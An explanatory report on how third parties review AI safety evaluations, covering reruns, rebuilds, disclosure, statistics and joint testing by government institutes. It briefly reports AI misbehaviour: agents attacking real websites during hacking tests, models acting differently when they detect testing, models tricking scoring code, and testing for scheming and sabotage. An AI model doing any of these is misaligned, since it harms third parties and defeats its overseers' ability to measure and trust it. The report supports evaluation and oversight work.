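# Independent Review of AI Safety Evaluations: Staffing, Expertise and the Reproducibility of Findings

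## Who checks AI safety evaluations, and what checking involves

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has a dangerous capability, behaves harmfully, or has safeguards that work. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these tests on their own models. For example, they test whether a model can break into a computer network, whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, and whether it lies about what it has done. The developer (the company that built the model) uses the results to help decide whether to release the model and which requests it should refuse, and usually publishes some of the results.

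The developer of an AI system has a financial interest in the results of its safety evaluations, which is the most obvious reason for someone else to check them. A reviewer is any person, organisation or AI system that checks a safety evaluation it did not produce. A third party is a reviewer that is neither the developer nor one of its customers.

Demand for third-party evaluators jumped in 2026. Over the summer, AI agents (models that act on computers with little supervision) attacked real business and government websites while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and several similar admissions followed. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, argued in *Embedded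 Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Chief executives promised outside assessment, and in late September six companies signed a White House document repeating the pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work inside the company. Many safety researchers thought the terms much narrower than the promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

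### From a question to a published number

A developer releasing a model might report, for example, that it completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks. That result would depend on many choices.

A safety evaluation begins with a risk. Developers keep written safety frameworks that name severe harms and set thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a process with two stages. The developer tests whether a model crosses a threshold and, if it does, tests whether the safeguards work. Suppose a developer worries that its model could let an unskilled criminal break into a company's network. Its staff ask security experts which step of a break-in currently stops such people, and they decide to test the model on that step.

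Next the team builds the tasks and the harness. The forty tasks are "capture the flag" exercises. In each, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and report a secret string stored there as proof that it got in. The harness is the software around the model: the prompt that explains the job, the command line and hacking tools, the limit on how many steps the model may take, and the code that scores the answer.

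The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A model with a clumsy prompt or too few steps will fail tasks it could have solved, and the low score will give false reassurance. So engineers rewrite prompts, add tools and raise limits. Sometimes they swap in a version of the model with less safety training, so that refusals don't hide ability. Recent models can also often detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently because of it. In an open statement that appears in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that the field is losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

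In this case a program can do the scoring by comparing two strings, but somebody still has to decide what counts as solving a task. If the model gets ten attempts at each task and one success is enough, it might score 12, but if only first attempts count, it might score 7. Many evaluations have no secret string to compare. If the task is to plan a laboratory experiment, a human expert or another AI model has to grade the answer against a rubric.

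The developer then has to interpret the number. If its threshold is 15 of 40, the model falls below it, and the developer may conclude that the model would give criminals no serious help. That conclusion depends on how closely capture-the-flag exercises resemble break-ins at real companies, and the Frontier Model Forum itself lists the possibility that such exercises measure puzzle-solving instead. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results about anything outside the specific settings of the test.

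The report comes last. Developers usually publish a system card, which sets out a model's test results at release. Some also write risk reports, which are longer, evidence-based arguments about how much risk their models pose. The invented model's system card might contain little more than the sentence about 12 of 40 and a reassuring paragraph. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely tell from public information what the precise conditions of a test were, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

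Evaluation, review and audit are different activities, though journalists and lawmakers tend to say "evaluator" for everybody involved. Running the forty tasks is an evaluation. Checking whether somebody else's result of 12 out of 40 is right, and whether it supports the conclusion, is a review. Brundage and colleagues define an audit, which is broader, as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor at the invented developer would also ask whether the company tests the models that only its own staff use, who approved the release, and whether anyone pressured them to approve it.

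Outside experts sometimes help produce an evaluation rather than check it. A developer with no biologists, for example, may hire a biosecurity group to design its biology test. The Frontier Model Forum calls this supplementation. Someone else would then have to review the test.

### Who does the checking

The reviewers closest to an evaluation are the developer's own staff. Anthropic, for instance, internally reviewed its risk report on possible sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of that internal review among the evidence kept from an earlier METR review. Staff reviewers know the systems better than any outsider, but their employer has a launch date to meet, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

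METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that accepts no compensation for its assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists them, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Most were partnerships with the developer, but a few, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement, so a reviewer does not always need an invitation. Transluce, another non-profit, is examining OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model does what its developer intends) to see what they miss, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and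 reported on the model in July 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

Commercial firms are also becoming involved. Anthropic is arranging for Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to evaluate models and carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards), according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Goodfire, one of the four organisations that OpenAI named in November, will analyse models during training. This analysis is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it sounds closer to supplementing OpenAI's work than to reviewing it.

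Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who works on AI evaluations, told NPR that academics can also do this work. Competitors can too: in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that lobbies for independent verification of AI companies, estimates that the pool is still only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

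### Four ways to check "12 of 40"

Suppose the invented claim has three faults. The scoring code accepts any text in the right format, so three of the twelve successes are wrong guesses and the true count is nine. The harness stops the model after 30 steps, but the model would solve 20 tasks if it were allowed 300. Every task is a puzzle on a single machine, but the original worry was about company networks. The faults a reviewer finds depend heavily on how they conduct the review.

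In a reading review, the reviewer judges the developer's evidence and argument without running any tests. The reviewer may see much more than the system card. For its review of an Anthropic pilot risk report, METR had internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A careful reader of the hacking claim would notice that single-machine puzzles reveal little about networks, and would probably ask why the limit was 30 steps. The reader would almost certainly miss the scoring bug unless they asked for the code and read it line by line. Reading reviews can still be harsh. METR (2026) judged that one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

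In a rerun, the reviewer repeats the test with the original code, data and settings. The model will again solve about 12 of the 40 tasks. If it had the same 30 per cent chance on every task, the count would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 2.9, and most reruns would land between 6 and 18. (Real models solve some tasks nearly every time and others never, which narrows the spread.) With a threshold of 15, this variation could determine whether the developer must provide stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors mostly repeat results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, which makes sense given this variation. A rerun can expose a fluke or a copying error, but not the scoring bug, because the same faulty code will accept the same kind of wrong guess again.

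To rebuild a test, the reviewer writes it again from its description and runs the new version. The new scoring code accepts only the correct string, and the count comes out at 9. A gap of three could easily be due to chance, so the reviewer has to compare the two sets of results task by task to find the three false successes. But the description specified 30 steps and single machines, so the rebuild has both of those faults too. The Frontier Model Forum uses "replication testing" for both reruns and rebuilds, though the difference matters here. It observes that errors in the original test may emerge when outsiders follow the documented procedure, which is an argument for rebuilding.

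In an own-method test, reviewers design their own test to answer the same question about the model. Here that might be a mock company network of a dozen machines, with 300 steps allowed. If the model took over the network in three out of ten attempts, the developer's conclusion would be in doubt even if its count were correct. OpenAI says the outside teams that test its models apply their own methods. For GPT-5, their subjects included long-horizon autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

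When reviewers test a model with their own methods and get a different result, nobody can tell straight away who made the mistake. If the model had failed on the mock network, it might have lacked the ability, or the reviewer might have been bad at eliciting it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality and that few people combine elicitation skill with deep knowledge of a field like biology or hacking. Agreement is more informative, because two teams that reach the same conclusion by different methods are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

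| Fault behind the claim | Reading review | Rerun | Rebuild | Own-method test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The count came from a lucky run | Only if the developer reports repeats | Yes, with enough repeats | Yes, with enough repeats | Rarely |
| The scoring code accepts wrong answers | Only if the reviewer reads the code | No | Yes | Rarely, since the totals are not comparable |
| The step limit is too low | Often, if the developer states it | No | No | Yes |
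| The tasks do not match the risk | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The conclusion outruns the numbers | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |

A reviewer who does a rerun, a rebuild or an own-method test re-derives the finding, meaning that they reach it from evidence they produced, while a reviewer who only reads does not. Reading is not a lesser form of review, though, because a good reader may notice in an afternoon that the question was badly chosen, and a team that spends weeks on a rebuild may never consider whether it was.

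### Would another reviewer find the same thing?

The discussion so far has assumed a competent reviewer without specifying which one. If the invented developer had given access to a different, equally competent reviewer, would the finding have been the same, and what would it take to get that second answer? Reviewers are interchangeable if they would report the same finding given the same access and task. Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers, which worries experts, according to Reuters. This matters much less if reviewers are interchangeable. Otherwise, the finding depends partly on who the reviewer is, and a single review that finds no problems is weaker evidence than it appears.

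The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, concedes that the results of adversarial testing depend heavily on the tester's skill and creativity, that judgements about a safety argument vary with the reviewer's expertise, and that assessors' results are hard to compare without technical standards. Having a second team repeat an evaluation would check its findings directly, but this takes qualified people, computing power and time before a launch. Time is already short for the first team. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

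## What a second team needs in order to repeat a result

A second team can't repeat a safety evaluation without the first team's materials, even if it has the right people and plenty of time. The hypothetical developer published only a reassuring paragraph and one sentence about 12 of 40 hacking tasks, so an outsider could neither rerun its test nor rebuild it.

### What the first team has to hand over

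The second team has to know exactly which model to test. Developers often update a model without changing its name, and they sometimes test versions that they never release to the public. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an unrepeatable study whose researchers used a company's model over the internet and did not report its version, its settings or the standing instructions it ran under. If the model has changed since the first test, the second team will be testing a different one. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, nobody can rerun the test.

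The second team also has to know which safeguards were on. If the first team tested a version with less safety training and the second tests the public one, the public model will refuse some of the hacking tasks, the refusals will count as failures, and the first team will appear to have exaggerated the model's abilities. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a developer who reports only results with safeguards on can make a model look safer than it will be once users find a way round them.

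A second team also needs the same prompts and tools. A model with a program that scans a network for open services will break into more machines than a model with only a command line. Web search is hard to reproduce because the web changes every day, so two teams with identical code may still give the model different information. Anthropic avoided this problem in one evaluation by using a fixed index of about 100,000 human-checked web documents, according to Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference).

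A second team also needs the original settings, which cause a lot of trouble when they are missing. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of each token, the word or piece of a word that it produces next. Limits on tokens, steps and time determine when the model has to stop, and a higher step limit would have raised the invented model's score. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a public collection of more than 70 evaluations, which volunteers rebuild from published papers. The maintainers run leading models on part of each rebuild and investigate if the score is more than 5 per cent away from the original. They find such gaps fairly common, because the original researchers often did not publish the temperature or say which of a company's access points they used. The problem is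 presumably worse for private tests that are described only in a paragraph of a system card.

Without the scoring code, or the instructions to whoever graded the answers, a second team may be running a different test under the same name. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions from SecureBio about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported that its model o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. It had asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. Somebody who knew only the name of the test and the figure of 59 per cent might have run the harder version, got 44, and concluded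 that OpenAI had inflated its result. They would also have found an improvement between the two models that OpenAI's version did not show. (Where people do the grading, even the full instructions may not be enough, because experts disagree about what a good answer is.)

The second team also needs the tasks themselves. If it has to write forty hacking tasks of its own, it is testing by its own method, and a different score no longer means that anyone made a mistake.

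If the developer compared the model with people, the second team needs to know who those people were and what they did. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, and the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had, so their scores on that test are not directly comparable.

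Finally, the second team should have the raw transcripts, the complete records of what the model wrote and did on each task. Nobody can rerun a test from transcripts, but they show why the model failed or succeeded. Abbas and colleagues read them by hand to catch broken tools, which lower scores, and models that tricked the scoring code. In the invented test, the transcripts alone would be enough to find the three wrong guesses that the scoring code accepted.

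### What developers have reason to keep back

Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, along with the answers, would give some help to anyone trying to make one. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which will then memorize the answers. Developers also don't want competitors to have their models or learn how those models were trained.

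*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information into three levels. The main findings, study limitations and scores on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) can go to everyone. Detailed evaluation methods and full descriptions of the feared attack go to trusted networks, and private datasets and specific weaknesses of the model stay private. These restrictions may well be right for biology, but a team outside the trusted networks could not rebuild the test. It could only check whether the conclusion sounded reasonable.

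There seems to be much less reason to withhold the model version, the token limit or the number of runs, since publishing them would not help a terrorist or spoil the test. Developers could often publish more about the tasks too. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but Reed and colleagues could not tell from the report whether the questions tested factual recall or planning. Publishing one question with the dangerous parts blacked out would have made this clear while keeping the other 32 secret.

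Where there is a good reason for secrecy, the developer can share the materials with the second team without making them public. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave sensitive details out of its report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. This is much better than nothing, but the independent body is only reviewing documents unless it also runs the test.

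Vishwarupe and colleagues go further and would make what researchers may claim depend on how much they disclose. They want NeurIPS to require each paper to list its safety claims and the evidence needed to check them. Researchers who publish everything needed for a rerun could make their claims in full. Those who show sensitive material only to a confidential panel could make strong but qualified claims. Those who show it to nobody could still mention the result, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. This would give researchers a reason to share, but a conference can only set rules for papers submitted to it, and developers make most of their safety claims in system cards on their own websites.

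Secure access also needs some engineering. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, worry mainly about theft, since a foreign intelligence service might copy a model that reviewers can examine remotely. They recommend confidentiality agreements, testing on the developer's premises, and secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer where a program can run without outsiders reading its data. With what they call de facto white-box access, a reviewer can run any analysis on a model but can't take a copy away. In March 2025 they thought testing on the premises was the best arrangement but not yet feasible. By late 2026 OpenAI had named outside organisations that would work inside the company, so the obstacle seems to have been developers' unwillingness.

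Reviewers also need to keep their test tasks private, because a developer could store and train on any tasks sent to a model on its servers. Abbas and colleagues struggled to get results on other people's private test sets because each owner restricted access differently, and they call for a single trusted procedure.

### How far apart two scores must be

Suppose the second team gets everything it needs, runs the test and reports a different score. The first thing to rule out is luck.

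Count a solved task as 1 and a failed one as 0. If the model's chance of success is p, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far a score typically lands from the true rate. In the invented hacking test, with 12 successes in 40 tasks, it is about 7 percentage points. This is the same spread as in the previous section, where it was given as 2.9 of the 40 tasks.

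Now suppose a developer reports that its model solves 70 per cent of tasks and a reviewer finds 62 per cent, each using 100 tasks drawn independently from the same large pool. The developer's standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points, and the reviewer's is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or 4.9 points. To get the standard error of the difference, square both, add them and take the square root:

√(4.6² + 4.9²) ≈ 6.7 points

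The gap of 8 points is therefore about 1.2 standard errors. This is below the conventional threshold of about 1.96, which luck alone exceeds only one time in twenty. So the reviewer hasn't refuted the developer's result, but hasn't confirmed much either, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +21 points. The two results are compatible with perfect agreement, and also with the developer's set-up getting 20 points more out of the model.

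More tasks would help, but it takes a lot of them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap between 70 and 62 per cent, each side needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.08² ≈ 550 tasks

where 0.84 is the extra margin that gives the 80 per cent chance. Forty tasks a side, as in the hacking test, would reliably detect only a gap of about 30 points. Writing 550 realistic break-ins or laboratory problems is out of the question for most teams.

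If both teams use the same tasks, they remove the part of the noise in the example that comes from one team happening to draw easier tasks than the other. Abbas and colleagues use this paired method to compare models, and it works equally well for comparing two teams' results on one model. The teams subtract one result from the other on each task, which gives 1, 0 or −1. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n.

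Suppose both teams' runs succeed on 60 of the 100 tasks, only the developer's succeeds on 10, only the reviewer's succeeds on 2, and both fail on 28. The scores are still 70 and 62 per cent, but the standard error of the difference falls to 3.4 points. The gap is now 2.4 standard errors, so luck is a poor explanation. Pairing helps much less if the teams disagree about many tasks in both directions. If only the developer's run solved 24 tasks and only the reviewer's solved 16, the gap is again 8 points, but the standard error is 6.3. Reviewers can make this comparison only if the developer releases its results for each task, not just a headline percentage in a system card.

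Repeated runs deal with a different kind of noise. A model may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. If each task is run K times, the variance of the average score is

(B + W / K) / n

where B is the variance in difficulty between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Take a score of 70 per cent, with the total variance of 0.21 split into 0.14 for B and 0.07 for W. Ten runs of each of 100 tasks would cut the standard error only from 4.6 to 3.8 points, since no number of repeats makes up for an unlucky choice of tasks. Abbas and colleagues recommend trying 100 questions ten times each to estimate the two variances, then choosing K so that W / K is much smaller than B. Here five runs would be plenty.

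That advice is for somebody who wants to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. A team checking a rerun wants to know whether two set-ups give the same score on these particular tasks. Both set-ups use the same tasks, so the choice of tasks cancels out and only W, the run-to-run variance, matters. If W is about 0.07 for both teams, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.7 points after one run each and 1.2 points after ten. After ten runs each, a gap of 8 points would be overwhelming evidence that the set-ups differ in some way, though it would not show which team was wrong.

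Few teams can afford to run every question in an evaluation. Contributors to the collection that Abbas and colleagues maintain often test a random 10 to 20 per cent of the questions, or spend at most $100. With 50 questions and a true success rate of 70 per cent, the standard error is 6.5 points, so even a flawless rebuild would differ from the original score by more than five points about four times in ten. The maintainers acknowledge that small samples add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

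### How often the materials are public

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information is public. They reviewed 52 papers and interviewed practitioners to decide what an evaluation report should contain. Then they combined existing databases of results, matched different names for the same model or test, and used software to check for missing fields. In June 2026 their collection held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

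The study set a very low minimum for a rerun. A record had to give the temperature and the maximum number of tokens and, for tests of AI agents, also the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. Of the 50,461 entries checked, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a metric (the scoring rule), 96.5 per cent lacked at least one of these fields. Every entry for an agent test lacked the plan and the limits. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6 per cent of them on average.

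The test behind the 96.5 per cent figure is too lenient in one way and too strict in another. An entry passes if it has the two settings, even when nobody could find the hardware or the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). But it fails if the developer reported the temperature in an appendix and nobody copied it into a database.

Results were rarely repeated, too. Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2 per cent had results from only one party. I would expect this of any collection with thousands of obscure models, since nobody has much reason to test most of them twice.

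More organisations report results for famous models than for other models. Nineteen had reported results for GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, a popular test of knowledge and reasoning, 41.4 per cent of the 401 models tested had results from at least two organisations.

In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric (51.9 per cent), the scores differed by more than 5 per cent of the metric's range. Counted by pairs of model and benchmark, the share is only 7.2 per cent, probably because most pairs with several reporters had no metric in common. The 5 per cent threshold doesn't allow for sampling error, so the gap between 70 and 62 per cent in the example above would count as a divergence. But sampling error can't explain the largest gaps. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent, a difference of more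 than eight standard errors. Reuel and colleagues think differences in set-up are the likely cause. On MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported a score of 20.9 per cent for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8, but they may have tested different models, since Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes.

The study covers public benchmarks of all kinds, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so it can't show how often a second team would confirm a developer's private test of hacking or biology. Its figures for safety benchmarks are more encouraging than the rest, with developers the only source for 0.8 per cent of results, against 15.1 per cent for agent benchmarks. But the tests that matter most for a release decision are often unavailable to outsiders. The joint exercises of government AI safety institutes, described in the next section, provide better evidence on what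 happens when teams share a test.

### Three standards for reporting

Researchers have proposed several formats for reporting more of this information. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who did it, what access they had and who paid. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025), a separate project from Evaluation Cards, proposes a short summary of a model's results that non-experts can read. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts, has 28 criteria and so far covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities.

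| What the report should give | Audit Cards | EvalCards | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Level of access, with or without safeguards | Name of the model | Exact version and active safeguards |
| Prompts and settings | Left to guidance for each type of test | Prompting method for each score | Detailed account of elicitation |
| Scoring | How to interpret the scores | Metric for each score | Method, grading criteria and graders |
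| Uncertainty | Limitations of the findings | No separate field | Number of runs and a measure of uncertainty |
| Human baseline | Left to guidance for each type of test | No separate field | Who took part and how they scored |
| Evaluator's background and funding | Yes | Name of any outside evaluator | Not among the criteria |

STREAM is the most useful of these for a team that wants to repeat a test, while Audit Cards best helps a reader decide whether to trust the people who ran the test. A developer could reasonably use both.

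Reports published before or around the time of these proposals fell well short of them. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. Reports did best on the limitations of their findings (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They scored only 0.35 on access and resources, and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Dhar and colleagues filled in example cards from published information. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has no entries under safety evaluations or outside risk assessments.

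Reed and colleagues, all of whom had helped to write STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed of spring 2025. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, the group then settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. All three reports missed the same seven of the 23 criteria, including a full account of elicitation, without which a second team would struggle to repeat a test. At least one report partly or fully met each of the other 16, so the developers could improve considerably by copying each other.

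All three reports predate STREAM, so they provide a baseline for measuring its uptake but no evidence of uptake. Vishwarupe and colleagues aligned the list of claims in their NeurIPS proposal with STREAM, but that is another proposal, not a developer's report. Reuel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most reporting formats remained proposals, which they attribute to the work of filling in another form by hand, so they used software to collect the information for Evaluation Cards. Software can collect only published information, however, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed report may not be enough to repeat a result if the model, the harness or the test is private.

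## What happens when different teams test the same model

Government institutes show most clearly whether reviewers are interchangeable. Since 2024, the AI safety institutes of several countries have belonged to an international network whose members sometimes test the same model and compare findings. Their advantage over most outside reviewers is that they can look at each other's code.

### Three institutes and one old model

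In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The model is long out of date, and the tests were easy even then. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0 of questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) explained that the purpose was to learn how to test a model jointly, so it mattered little that nobody would learn anything new about Llama.

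On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The model got 89.9 per cent of the problems right in Singapore's test, 94.8 per cent in the UK's and 96.4 per cent in the US's. The British and American teams put the uncertainty in their scores at about half a percentage point, so luck could not explain the 6.5-point gap between the Singaporean and American results.

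The teams then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had written different code to pick the final answer out of the model's step-by-step arithmetic. They had also set different limits on how many tokens the model could produce, and a model that hits the limit before finishing its arithmetic never gives an answer. In both cases the software can mark a problem wrong that the model solved or would have solved. After the debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent. The share of answers it counted as wrong fell from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent, so well over half of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the software.

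| Institute | GSM8K, first score | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, reasoning before the answer |

The American and Singaporean scores ended up 0.2 points apart. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, perhaps because the British team had shown the model different examples.

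The SQuAD2.0 scores were even further apart, but for another reason. The score, called F1, combines how much of the model's answer belongs in the correct answer with how much of the correct answer the model gave. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team spent extra time writing detailed ones and had the model reason before it answered, and its score was more than 9 points higher than the British one. Debugging would not have closed this gap, because each team's code did what the team wanted.

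Which of the three scores is most useful depends on the question. The American score is better for a developer assessing whether its model could help a criminal, because a determined criminal will also spend time on prompts. One of the other scores is better for estimating how the model will do for an ordinary user. The institutes suggested reporting how the score varies across prompting strategies, which seems better than arguing over a single number.

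A reader who saw only the scores, 89.9 against 96.4 and 73.3 against 82.7, could not have known that a bug caused the first gap and a choice of method caused the second. The two causes need different treatment. A team whose code has a bug is wrong and will usually admit it once somebody points to the line, but teams that use different methods have to agree on one beforehand or report what each of them did. In the invented hacking test, the scoring code that accepted wrong answers was a bug, and a second team could get the developer to correct it in an afternoon. The limit of 30 steps was a choice, and the second team and the developer might argue about it for months.

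### When institutes divide the work

The network's second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third examined agents, and the network published its results on 17 July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues) gave the full account in January 2026.

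Half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, some were innocent but contained a hidden malicious instruction, and some were innocent but easy to carry out unsafely. Depending on the language, the larger agent behaved safely on 33 to 57 per cent of tasks and the smaller one on 14 to 35 per cent.

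Although nine participants took part, these figures are limited evidence of whether reviewers are interchangeable, because Singapore ran all the main tests itself, once per agent and language. The other institutes mostly translated the tasks and judged the transcripts. This was a sensible way to compare languages, because differences between the teams' software could not affect the comparison. But nobody knows whether Kenya's institute would have got the same numbers as Singapore if it had run the tests.

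The institutes did judge the transcripts separately, and they sometimes disagreed. One annotator would see harm where another saw none. In doubtful cases, some annotators still chose a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked the case as impossible to assess. For the same English results, Canada's chapter gives the larger agent's pass rate as 57.1 per cent and France's gives it as 60 per cent, perhaps because only one team left the unassessable cases out of the total. AI judges disagreed with the human annotators more often, on about 23 per cent of cases for one judge and 28 per cent for the other, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

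The other half of the exercise tested hacking. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F, on two public collections of capture-the-flag tasks. To make sure their set-ups were consistent, they first ran both collections with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then changed different settings to see the effect. The main results pool all their runs, so they don't show how closely one institute's scores matched another's.

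The institutes found that the choice of test affected scores far more than the other choices they examined. Model E solved about 68 per cent of the tasks in one collection, Intercode, and about 11 per cent of those in the other, Cybench, which has professional-level tasks. Rewriting the prompts changed the Intercode scores by less than 6 points. Two careful reviewers who each picked a respectable existing set of hacking puzzles could therefore report very different but accurate results, one finding that the model solves two thirds of the puzzles and the other that it solves a tenth.

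Other settings mattered only for some models. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, although a token limit had helped cause the gap on GSM8K. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but it had been repeating itself without making progress, and a higher limit only prolonged this. Seah and colleagues warn that this result might not hold for more capable models. Temperature, the setting for randomness, had a clear effect on one model and none on the other.

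The report is inconsistent about which model was sensitive to temperature. In the detailed results, Model E's performance falls as the temperature rises, and its Intercode score dropped by about 39 per cent between the lowest and highest settings. The list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both identify Model F instead. Several separate analyses in the detailed results point to Model E, so the error is almost certainly in the list. It is a minor error, but nine institutes put their names to the report, and anyone who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

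Reading transcripts also helped the institutes find faults that they would never have found by comparing scores. The instructions for one Intercode task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt", when the real file was "encrypt.py". Four of ten attempts failed because of this. Every team that reruns Intercode will use the same faulty instructions, so their scores will agree but will all be slightly too low. More generally, a keyword search found signs of broken software or missing files in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. A better model might have worked around some of these problems, but the tests probably made both models look less capable than they were.

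### Two pipelines built separately

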